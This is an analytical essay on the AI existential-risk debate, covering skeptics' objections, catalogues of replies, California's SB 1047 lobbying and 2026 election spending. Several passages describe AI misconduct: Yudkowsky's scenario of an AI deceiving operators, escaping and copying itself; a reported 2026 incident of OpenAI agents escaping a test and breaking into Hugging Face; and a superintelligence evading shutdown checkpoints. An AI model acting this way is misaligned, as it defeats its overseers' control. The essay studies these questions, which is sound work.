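In a 2024 interview, Yann LeCun argued that superintelligence will arrive gradually. He expects engineers to first build systems about as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they go, much as they made turbojets safer over decades without starting from a general theory of safety. He thinks humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, and that nobody has much reason to build this desire into a machine. If some AI systems go rogue, he argues, people can use others against them.

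Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, while modifying itself. Testing can never make anyone completely certain of such a system, and there would be no second chance after an existential mistake.

The models found seven disagreements between the two men and classified three as roots:

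- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast)
- whether good AI systems can make the failures of bad ones recoverable (causal)
- whether the historical pattern of inventing countermeasures applies when a failure is final (factual)

The causal and factual roots seem to be the same disagreement, because in both LeCun is confident of recovery while Yampolskiy assumes there is no second chance. Their forecasts don't obviously conflict, since AI could improve gradually and still keep improving and modifying itself.

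Even in their conclusions, LeCun and Yampolskiy are closer than they sound. LeCun thinks the risk is manageable, and Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee safety forever. Airlines manage the risk of crashes without such a guarantee, but they can survive a crash. An AI failure might be unrecoverable, so much depends on how small the remaining risk is. A 0.1% chance of an unrecoverable failure each year adds up to about 10% over a century, and a 1% chance adds up to 63%. Neither man's argument, as the models extracted it, includes a figure like this.

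#### Andreessen and Yudkowsky

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about what counts as evidence. Andreessen called warnings about advanced AI untestable. He also found them contradictory, because the AI system they describe can destroy the world, yet a bug or a blindly followed rule can derail it. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI system deceives its operators, escapes through security holes, copies itself to poorly monitored computers and improves itself until it can kill everyone.

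The early steps that the warnings describe can be tested, and OpenAI's agents took one of them in July 2026 when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. This counts against Andreessen's claim that the warnings are untestable. Nobody has tested the last steps, which matter most, and nobody could do so safely.

#### Limits of the study

Fridman chooses his guests, and many are technical people, so their arguments may not represent those of politicians or campaigners. The study's 12,761 root disagreements also come from only 193 conclusions, each of which appears in many pairs. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions, and they estimate that causal disagreements exceeded their expected share by 6 to 17 percentage points.

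The models' accuracy is less clear. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against the models' summaries rather than the interviews. An earlier check by the same students, using the same thirty summaries, had found more problems. Koçak and colleagues report no similar human check of how the models sorted disagreements into types, and the LeCun example suggests one would be worthwhile.

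The study also provides little evidence on the policy claim. The podcast produced 157 conclusions on regulation, but Koçak and colleagues didn't compare the two sides on it. Values could well matter more on regulation, since people who agree about the danger may still weigh safety differently against freedom or economic growth.

### Two catalogues of objections

Yampolskiy sorted objections into six groups in 2021. He and Vemir Ambartsoumean published a much longer catalogue, *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey*, in 2023. The main objections can also be grouped by the claim they reject.

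| Claim | Objection | Reply in the catalogues |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Superintelligence is centuries away | Making it safe may take even longer |
| Capability | No clear path leads there from current methods | Researchers need all the time they can get, and current methods have not reached their limits |
| Capability | Self-improvement runs into limits of computation | Those limits may be above human ability |
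| Danger | AI won't want power unless someone programs it to | Seeking power is useful for many goals |
| Danger | Anything that smart would know what we meant | It could be very capable and still have different goals |
| Danger | We can just turn it off | We can't do that even with computer viruses, which are far less capable |
| Policy | Other problems are more urgent | Safe superintelligence could help to solve them |
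| Policy | Nobody can work on safety until the machine exists | Researchers already publish such work |
| Policy | Safety work slows a project down and lets rivals win | Software companies that skimp on security make the same mistake |

Some of these replies address a different claim. Even if superintelligence is centuries away, as some objectors say, making it safe could take longer. That would be a reason to start early, which supports the policy claim.

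Yampolskiy's reply to people who think superintelligence is impossible is weaker. He multiplies a tiny probability that they are wrong by the infinite value of the universe. The same calculation would justify almost any precaution. A skeptic could also use it against a ban, since a ban has a tiny chance of depriving humanity of an infinitely valuable future.

Yampolskiy reports that some people, including AI researchers, accept that AI might replace humanity but would welcome more advanced beings. This objection doesn't fit under any of the three claims. It is about values, so no discovery about AI would settle it.

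#### Diagnosis before reply

Yampolskiy explains why people are skeptics before he answers their objections. He lists non-experts, experts in the wrong field, professional skeptics, people who haven't read the literature, people who have heard only weak arguments or misunderstood good ones, and people with a bias or conflict of interest. He leaves almost no room for someone who has found a flaw in the best arguments, and writes that an intelligent person could hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced.

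He also labels one of his six groups "biased objections" and includes in it the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried, which surveys can check. He replies that the claim misrepresents researchers' views and that in any case nobody gets to "vote on reality or truth". But his own definition of denial relies on a scientific consensus, so he can't consistently treat consensus as irrelevant when it doesn't support the warnings.

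His treatment of expertise has a similar problem. He is right that someone can build AI without being an expert on its safety. But people often become safety researchers because they are already worried, so a consensus among them is weaker evidence than it may seem.

The 2023 catalogue sorts objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". That heading covers both people who think superintelligence is thousands of years away and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who put the chance of things going well by default at 90%. Shah seems a poor fit for the heading, since he sees a 10% chance of things going badly and works on preventing it.

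Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are inconsistent about critics' motives. They hope to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later say that they can't in good faith judge whether a skeptic has a hidden agenda. They then invite readers to ask why people on both sides make weak arguments, which is fairer. Both catalogues answer most of the objections they describe, so they aren't simply Bulverism. But they label an objection a bias or an illusion before giving any reason to think it is wrong.

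### Three arguments written out in full

Philosophers have since treated some of the objections more carefully. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out three popular arguments as numbered premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and found none of them convincing. Uuk isn't a neutral judge, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger, but readers can check each step.

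#### Distraction

The first objection is that talk of extinction is a distraction, a claim Hoes and Gilardi tested on ordinary readers. In Swoboda and colleagues' version, such talk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies keep attention on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for that future.

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms through effects such as increased investment in AI. For each effect, they would have to show that it exists, that talk of extinction caused it and that it takes attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of this. ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. They concede that conflicts between addressing present harms and preventing a catastrophe are possible, since removing bias from training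 data might do nothing to prevent one.

The best reply to the Distraction Argument is that it assumes the danger is small, so it can't show that it is. Taking some attention away from other problems may be sensible if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, whereas any attention is wasted if the chance is one in a billion. The argument might still persuade someone who already doubts the danger to reject the policy claim.

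#### Human frailty

The second argument is that AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are careless, foolish or malicious. Objectors say we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, so we needn't devote much effort to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues' best reply is to ask what counts as a human failing. If it includes every decision that turns out badly, such as delegating too much research to AI, then the first premise is true of every technology and doesn't help us decide what to do. On a narrower definition, the premise may be false, because researchers who are each careful could still produce results that are dangerous in combination. Preventing human error also requires knowing which errors would be fatal. Airlines could train pilots to avoid stalls only after someone had studied how aircraft stall.

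#### Checkpoints

Objectors who make the third argument accept that a superintelligence is possible and that its goals might conflict with ours, but they say people would have several chances to stop it. People could decline to build it, which was Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer ("don't build one"). They could also keep control of its power supply and chips, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons or switch it off.

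Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail, because a superintelligence could anticipate them, copy itself or hack into whatever it wasn't allowed to use. But they define a superintelligence as far better than humans at virtually everything, and their conclusion almost follows from that definition. LeCun expects a long series of uneven systems before anything like that exists, and checkpoints might work on those.

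The earliest checkpoint is the most promising, but people would have to recognize the danger in time and agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt they would, because no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter. In August 2026, however, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its training on its own for two weeks. This is some evidence for the checkpoints argument, although OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into another company.

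Another reply is that "don't build one" is very close to the policy claim, because somebody has to make sure that nobody builds the machine, including competitors who expect to profit from it. A person who isn't worried because they think humanity can stop in time has a reason to support rules that would make it stop.

### How the objections changed

In 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed concerns about the long-term future of AI. According to Yampolskiy, the panel doubted that AI systems would design ever more intelligent successors or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It recommended telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were.

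Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, made the best-known version of the "not soon" objection in 2015, when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In a reply that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, Stuart Russell pointed out that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but laboratories are spending heavily on making AI more capable. He said a better comparison would be a plan to send everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

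In 2016, a report on life in 2030 from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) said that there was no race of superhuman robots on the horizon "or probably even possible". In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell found it remarkable that AI researchers would suggest their own field's long-standing goal was impossible. He pointed out that the report gave no evidence, then guessed that the researchers might want an uncomfortable problem to go away or might be closing ranks against what they saw as an attack on AI. He addressed the argument before the motives, as C. S. Lewis recommended. But the AI100 panel was writing about the next fifteen years and made the remark in passing, so it may have been careless rather than in denial.

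Two open letters changed the debate in 2023: the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March and the CAIS statement on extinction in May. Many of the best-known objections were now about which AI risks should come first rather than when advanced AI would arrive. A *Nature* editorial in June replied that people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. That month, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion. In October Aidan Gomez, who runs an AI company, also contrasted doomsday scenarios with more immediate dangers.

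In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to all three claims. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, thought people could control it by fairly ordinary means, and opposed drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few organizations.

#### Did the same people move?

This history seems to support the common suspicion that objectors said "not soon" until AI improved and then switched to "do not regulate". To test it, we need to track what individual objectors said over time.

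Ng comes closest to fitting the pattern. On Fridman's podcast in 2020, he argued that talk of aligning human-level AI distracts from problems such as job losses. In October 2023, he told the *Australian Financial Review* that lobbyists were using fears of extinction to promote laws that would damage open-source AI. But he still thought human-level AI was decades away, so he had added objections without dropping his first one.

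Others don't fit the pattern. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice a machine trying to wipe them out and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from misuse. LeCun kept to the same point about evolved drives, making it on Facebook before Yampolskiy's 2021 catalogue and again on the podcast in 2024. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that current methods will produce human-level AI, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and asked the US Senate for regulation. He rejected the "soon" in the capability claim but supported much of the policy claim.

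These four are too few and too famous to represent objectors in general. The change in 2023 came partly from people who had not been prominent in the earlier argument about dates. Gebru had worked for years on present harms such as bias, so she wasn't retreating from a failed forecast when she called talk of extinction a distraction.

Objections to AI regulation predate 2023. In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared proposing specific safety mechanisms for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Yampolskiy's 2021 list of objections includes the fear that warnings would bring regulation and the claim that nobody could ban AI research. Such objections probably became more common in 2023 because someone had proposed a pause, which gave objectors a specific policy to argue against.

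The podcast data might help settle how often individuals changed their minds. The odds that a guest's conclusion about AI was pessimistic were nearly 50% higher after ChatGPT's release, but that could be because Fridman invited different people. Koçak and colleagues excluded 40 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk in which both arguments came from the same person, sometimes in different episodes. Those pairs would be a good place to look for changes of mind, though some may just reflect a guest's mixed views.

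### Doubts about capability in 2026

Some objectors still reject the capability claim, and AI's recent progress hasn't refuted all of their arguments. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that their mistakes accumulate. If a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each word and cannot recover, it has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand words correctly.

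The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the model can't recover from mistakes. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. Its figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, was 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it gave at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Models could hardly complete such long tasks if they never corrected their mistakes. LeCun can still reply that a 50% success rate is a low standard, and that these are mostly software tasks, so a model that completes them may still understand less about the physical world than a cat does.

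Marcus disputes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). He has long argued that neural networks do badly on problems unlike those in their training. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve, tests for something close to this weakness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with software features OpenAI designed. Someone who shares Marcus's doubts can fairly attribute the difference to OpenAI's engineers, but would also have to explain how the best score rose from about 0.5% in March to 62.7% six months later.

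The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that progress should be accelerating if AI is greatly speeding up AI research, but he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities gives him some support, having risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024 with little sign of acceleration in 2026. However, Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May.

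Coding may never have been the bottleneck in research, or each advance may be harder than the last, so that AI's help only keeps progress steady. One of Fridman's guests similarly argued that science uses exponentially more resources to produce steady output, and that self-improving AI would face the same problem. But Naam's evidence counts only against an intelligence explosion. AI that keeps improving at its current rate could still become far more powerful than today's systems within a few years.

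On the podcast, LeCun said that engineers can build explicit guardrails, such as obeying humans, into the kind of AI he favours, but that large language models can't be controlled in this way. His reassurance therefore depends partly on language models failing to reach human level. If they do reach it, the lack of control he described would be a reason to worry about them.

### New evidence and new objections

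Someone who offers a second objection when his first fails may be looking for an excuse, or he may have had several reasons all along. People with several reasons usually start with the simplest, and "not for centuries" quickly ends a conversation about AI risk. If it stops being plausible, an honest person will move on to his next reason.

Old articles and podcasts can show whether LeCun held his second reason before he needed it. He clearly held his view about drives before language models became impressive, so he didn't invent it to replace a failed forecast.

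Suppose an objector thinks there is a 10% chance of very powerful AI by 2050, and a 10% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe soon after, which makes his overall estimate 1%. Then AI improves, and he raises the first figure to 80%. If the second figure stays the same, his overall estimate should rise to 8%. If he still says 1%, he must have cut the second figure to 1.25%, and he should be able to say what he learned that justified the cut. He might have a good answer, such as a new method of controlling AI. But if he has only moved from arguing about dates to arguing against regulation, he has no reason to stay at 1%, because a law can be a bad idea even if AI is dangerous.

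Most objectors never give figures, so outsiders usually can't do this calculation, but they can check whether someone admits a forecast was wrong. Someone who now says language models will never reach human level could also name in advance a task that would change his mind if a model did it.

People who issue warnings should pass the same tests. Many of them used to worry that AI would take instructions too literally, and they illustrated the danger with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and starved. Language models turned out to be fairly good at understanding what people mean, and the warnings now more often concern AI that understands our wishes but pursues other goals. That worry is also old, so it wasn't invented to replace the first one. But anyone who relied on the Midas argument should have become at least slightly less worried when language models began to understand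 what people meant, unless something else they learned outweighed it.

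## What companies and governments said and did about regulation

An article or interview shows what its author wanted the public to think. Companies and governments also leave internal memos, letters to legislators and donation records, and they make promises that they later keep or drop. This evidence can show whether a stated reason was the real one.

### ExxonMobil in private and in public

The best-documented conflict between a company's private and public statements about a danger concerns climate change. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from ExxonMobil and the two companies that merged to form it: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the *New York Times* written like opinion pieces). For each document, they recorded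 whether the writers acknowledged or doubted that climate change is real and caused by humans.

Many of the documents took no position. Among those that did, 83% of the peer-reviewed publications and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming, but only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% of the advertorials expressed doubt.

The 80% figure depends on Supran and Oreskes's choice not to count doubts that were reasonable at the time. They excused doubts about whether the planet was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubts about whether humans were the cause in documents up to 1995. Nearly all the internal documents are from before 1990. If the doubts are counted, 17% of the internal documents only acknowledged the problem, 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt, and 22% expressed only doubt. The memos therefore show scientists and managers who thought that carbon dioxide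 would probably warm the planet but weren't sure that it had started to, rather than executives who were certain of a catastrophe and hid it. Supran and Oreskes accept the company's claim that its researchers kept up with the science of their day.

The case against the company is based on its later conduct. In 1995, Mobil helped write a primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. In 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, a Mobil advertorial called the science "too uncertain to mandate a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil". These two documents are stronger evidence than the percentages, because the percentages combine Exxon's memos with Mobil's advertisements from before the 1999 merger. ExxonMobil denies suppressing its research and says it discussed the risks openly. Supran answered a published criticism of the analysis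 in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020).

The 1997 advertorial ties doubt about the facts to dislike of the remedy, which looks like solution aversion. But solution aversion involves actually doubting the facts, and the primer suggests that Mobil's own experts did not. A company that accepts a danger in its memos and denies it in its advertisements is misleading people, which is different from motivated reasoning. Internal records are therefore the best evidence that an institution had a motive, but they may also show that nobody's reasoning was motivated. Beliefs can differ within a company, though, and the executive who approved the advertorials may have talked himself into believing them.

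### Whether AI companies have similar records

In 2018 there was little sign that AI companies were publicly denying a danger their own staff privately accepted, as ExxonMobil had done. No company was paying for advertisements that cast doubt on superintelligence, as tobacco companies had begun to do about cancer in the 1950s. Of 45 projects then working on AI with human-like generality, only two dismissed the risks. But nobody had yet proposed rules that threatened the industry's profits. The companies that hosted these projects had plenty of money, and they could have found sincere skeptics to quote about a danger that nobody could demonstrate.

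Academics who remembered past funding cuts had a reason to dismiss superintelligence as hype. Early AI researchers had made grand predictions that failed, and after a critical report in 1973 the British science funding council slashed its support for the field. A company seeking investors, by contrast, would rather say that AI could become that capable. The academics' motive should have weakened as AI began to make money.

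Since then, companies have found large profits in AI and legislators have proposed rules, but most of the conflicts that have come to light are over whether companies meant what they said about regulation, rather than whether they accept that AI is dangerous. Court papers from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI include a 2015 email in which Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive, wrote that it would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, quoted this line in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) after the company opposed a safety bill in California, and they doubted that Altman had meant it. They also quoted his public statement that the worst case for AI could be "lights out for all of us", in which he openly accepted the danger.

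The same doubt arose in June 2023, when TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European Union officials the year before not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" by default under the AI Act. Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation shortly before the report. The two positions would be consistent if he wanted strict rules for dangerous systems and didn't think GPT-3 was one of them. The lobbying shows that OpenAI wanted lighter requirements for its products, but it doesn't show that the company privately feared something it publicly denied.

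No published record appears to show an AI company doing what Mobil did in the 1990s. This is only weak evidence that no unpublished one exists, because journalists obtained many of Exxon's memos more than thirty years after they were written.

### California's SB 1047

The letters companies sent about SB 1047, a California bill, are the best evidence after internal records. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in 2024. It would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and publish safety plans, pay for audits, keep the ability to shut down models they controlled, and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general could have sued them. Legislators softened the bill considerably in mid-August, so some of the objections below concern text that they later changed.

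#### Andreessen Horowitz

The venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen led much of the opposition. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called protecting Californians a laudable goal but attacked the bill's design. It argued that the size threshold would soon catch startups, that the terms were vague and that existing laws already banned bioweapons and large cyberattacks. It also argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden trade between states and that Chinese companies were catching up. The firm was open about its stake, disclosing that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies.

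Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, had gone further in June. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), an interview his firm published, he said legislators were preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns". He compared AI models to databases and thought they were highly unlikely to go rogue. So the firm disputed the danger claim when it spoke to startup founders, but mostly limited itself to disputing the policy claim when it wrote to a senator.

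This resembles ExxonMobil's pattern more than anything else in the SB 1047 record does, but only loosely. Both statements were public, and they came from different people. The letter also contains no admission of the danger, and a lawyer writing to the legislator who wrote a safety bill would naturally leave out the argument that safety is a fantasy.

#### Fei-Fei Li

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote the most influential article against the bill. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill…* (2024), she argued that developers can't predict every misuse of a model, that a mandatory "kill switch" would deter people who build on freely available models, and that university research would suffer. She acknowledged that academic models were below the bill's threshold, but feared they would cross it if public funding grew. She also objected that the bill ignored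 bias and deepfakes. She said she favoured AI legislation in general and offered to work with Wiener on it.

Li didn't mention in the article that she had founded an AI company. Fortune (2024), which had published the article, later reported that her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* that Andreessen Horowitz was one of World Labs' backers, and that the members of Congress who cited Li's article hadn't mentioned this. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) cited her as an example of opposition from "civil society and the public sector".

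None of this makes Li's arguments worse. But Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, was relying on Li's word when she cited her as California's top AI academic, so Li's interests mattered. Those interests were mixed. Li co-directed a university institute, and much of her article argues for public research, which doesn't obviously benefit her investors.

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two leading AI companies in San Francisco both wrote about the bill on 21 August, after the amendments. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill but supported its aim of making advanced AI safe. It argued that the federal government should handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks because they are matters of national security. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, help China and lead engineers to leave California.

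Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It expected AI to become capable of serious misuse, perhaps in as little as one to three years, and doubted that Congress would act in time. It mainly objected to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state act against a company before anything had gone wrong. Acting before harm occurs is what makes regulation precautionary, so Anthropic accepted the danger claim and most of the policy claim but wanted less precaution. It reasoned that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked, and that fixed rules might make more sense in two or three years.

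The company also worried that burdensome or illogical rules would damage the reputation of the whole effort to prevent catastrophe. This is close to a fear of solution aversion, in which people doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions.

#### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve" and wrote that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic tasks. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

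| Who | Claim attacked | Stated reason | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Policy | Vague terms, costs to startups, China | Investments in nearly 100 AI companies |
| Midha | Danger and policy | Rogue AI is highly unlikely, and the law should target misuse | Partner in the same firm |
| Li | Policy | Harm to open models and universities | Her AI startup and her university institute |
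| OpenAI | Policy, at the state level | National security is a federal matter | Develops models the bill would cover |
| Anthropic | Part of the policy | Too early to enforce rules before harm | Also develops such models, but already had a similar safety plan |
| Newsom | Policy, in this form | Size is a poor measure of danger | A state economy with many AI companies |

None of the six disputed the capability claim, and only Midha plainly disputed the danger. A financial motive could lead AI companies and their investors to deny both the danger and policy claims, but most of them here attacked only the policy. Denying the danger would have been awkward for OpenAI after what Altman had said about it.

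### When the stated reasons are good enough

Someone who thinks AI could kill millions of people can still have good reasons to oppose a particular law, the simplest being that it is poorly drafted. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who took the risks seriously, wrote that the amended bill still had substantial problems because it relied on underdeveloped standards and tests. The legislature evidently thought some of the early complaints were fair, because it removed a proposed new regulator from the bill and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Critics with a financial interest had made some of the same complaints.

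Cost can also be a sufficient reason, though it is harder to cite against this bill than against a halt. Anthropic, one of the companies that would have paid, called the burden feasible and pointed out that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans similar to those the bill required.

An honest person who fully accepts the danger of advanced AI could support or oppose a slowdown, depending on their guess about how likely a Chinese company would be to overtake American ones. Suppose American companies are certain to build very powerful AI first if they continue at their current speed, with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Slowing down would cut that chance to 6% if they still came first, but it would be 15% if a less careful Chinese company overtook them. If a slowdown gave the Chinese company a 40% chance of coming first, the overall risk would be 9.6%, slightly lower than without a slowdown.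 If it gave the company a 50% chance, the overall risk would rise to 10.5%.

By the same calculation, the argument is much weaker against a mild law. Suppose a bill like SB 1047 cut the risk from 10% to 9% and slowed companies very little. It would still be worth passing unless it gave the Chinese company more than about a 17% chance of overtaking them, which would be a lot for a requirement to publish and follow a safety plan. Anyone who opposes regulation because of competition with China should also welcome rules that bind Chinese companies. The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to start talks, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. How American companies respond to those talks will show how much of their objection was about China.

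### Where the stated reasons fall short

Some objections to SB 1047 are harder to explain without a motive. Midha claimed that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly" be used for certain attacks. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely points out that the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which under the bill's text did not mean full or practical certainty. Andreessen Horowitz quoted those words in its August letter and complained that they were too vague.

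Two of the firm's arguments about the threshold also fail. Midha said a fixed threshold would soon cover many more models because better algorithms will let models match today's largest ones with far less computing power. But models that need less computing power are more likely to fall below a fixed threshold. The firm gives a better reason in its letter, that companies keep using more computing power, but it applies the wrong threshold to existing models. It counts at least three as above 3×10²⁵ operations, which in the passage it quotes is the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covers. Companies had trained those three models from scratch, for which the threshold was more than three times as high.

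All three mistakes made the bill look harsher than it was. Honest mistakes should sometimes make it look milder, so the pattern suggests motivated reasoning or deliberate exaggeration, though three mistakes are too few to be sure. Other opponents made similar claims. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At that time, the criminal offence in the bill was perjury, and Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged in its letter that perjury has to be wilful.

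The bill's supporters exaggerated too. Wiener said OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). But the company had criticised the provisions giving state agencies responsibility for national security risks.

#### OpenAI's preference for federal rules

Wiener still had a point, because OpenAI objected to state regulation as such, and no amendment to a state bill could have satisfied it. Anthropic asked for specific changes, got many of them and became more favourable, as a company that objects to the drafting should. OpenAI's objection can't be tested in this way. A company also risks little by making such an objection if Congress isn't going to act, and Saunders and Kokotajlo thought OpenAI knew this. They wrote that its complaints "don't seem in good faith".

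OpenAI said it had endorsed three bills in Congress. It described one as giving legal backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, one as giving researchers access to computing resources, and one as paying for education in AI. None would have required developers to do anything. OpenAI also praised an executive order for its voluntary commitments.

Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that OpenAI had already promised to do most of what SB 1047 required, so the bill would mainly make those promises enforceable. A company could sincerely intend to keep its promises and still not want to be sued over how well it had kept them, especially while the science was changing. A company that expected to break its promises would also want to avoid such lawsuits.

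The threat that companies would leave California was also weak. Saunders and Kokotajlo recalled that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU AI Act and then stayed in Europe. They also noted that the bill covered anyone who did business in California, so moving its head office to Texas would not have exempted a company. Andreessen Horowitz, however, found no such link to California in the bill's text. The firm also pointed out that Apple and Meta were withholding AI models from the EU because of its rules.

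The following year, OpenAI acted more in line with its stated reason. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) announced that it intended to sign the EU's code of practice for AI, which it said already contained many of the requirements California was considering, and asked the state not to duplicate them. A company that objected to all binding rules would have been less likely to do this, though OpenAI would also save money by not having to comply with the same rules twice.

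#### Newsom's threshold

Vetoing SB 1047 was an odd response if Newsom's main worry was that the bill missed small, dangerous models, since the veto left large ones uncovered too. A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. So the threshold alone can't have been decisive, and SB 53's lighter requirements probably mattered more.

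The second bill is also evidence that Newsom was sincere. He had promised to keep working on legislation, and a governor who only wanted to please the industry could have let the subject drop. He may have wanted both to protect his state's economy and to regulate AI.

### Money in the 2026 elections

By 2026 both sides were spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Its strategist said the network supports candidates who understand the need for a national framework, and it opposes a patchwork of state laws.

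Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight of AI. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the group's political committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Critics call Anthropic's funding an attempt at regulatory capture, in which a company supports rules that hurt its rivals more than itself.

A large donation shows that the donor cares about the result, but someone who sincerely thinks state laws will ruin American AI would give as readily as someone protecting his investments. The choice of candidates is more informative about motive. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, out of Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He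 lost the primary in June.

But Bores was running for federal office. If the donors objected only to each state making its own rules, he should have been less of a problem for them in Congress than in New York. The campaign against him makes more sense if they disliked strict rules at any level of government. They might reply that he would have used his seat to stop Congress from overriding state laws. In that case, they should be willing to support a candidate who wants strict national rules that replace those of the states. A list of the candidates they backed, sorted by what each wanted Congress to do, would help settle this.

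The November results are weaker evidence about public opinion than either side claimed. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, including Wiener. But NDTV Profit notes that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI.

Many Democrats also won because of national politics, regardless of AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million. In September, Brockman canceled a further $25 million he had planned to give to Leading the Future's network, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites the *New York Times*. He may have changed his mind about regulation, or decided that the donations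 were hurting his company's reputation.

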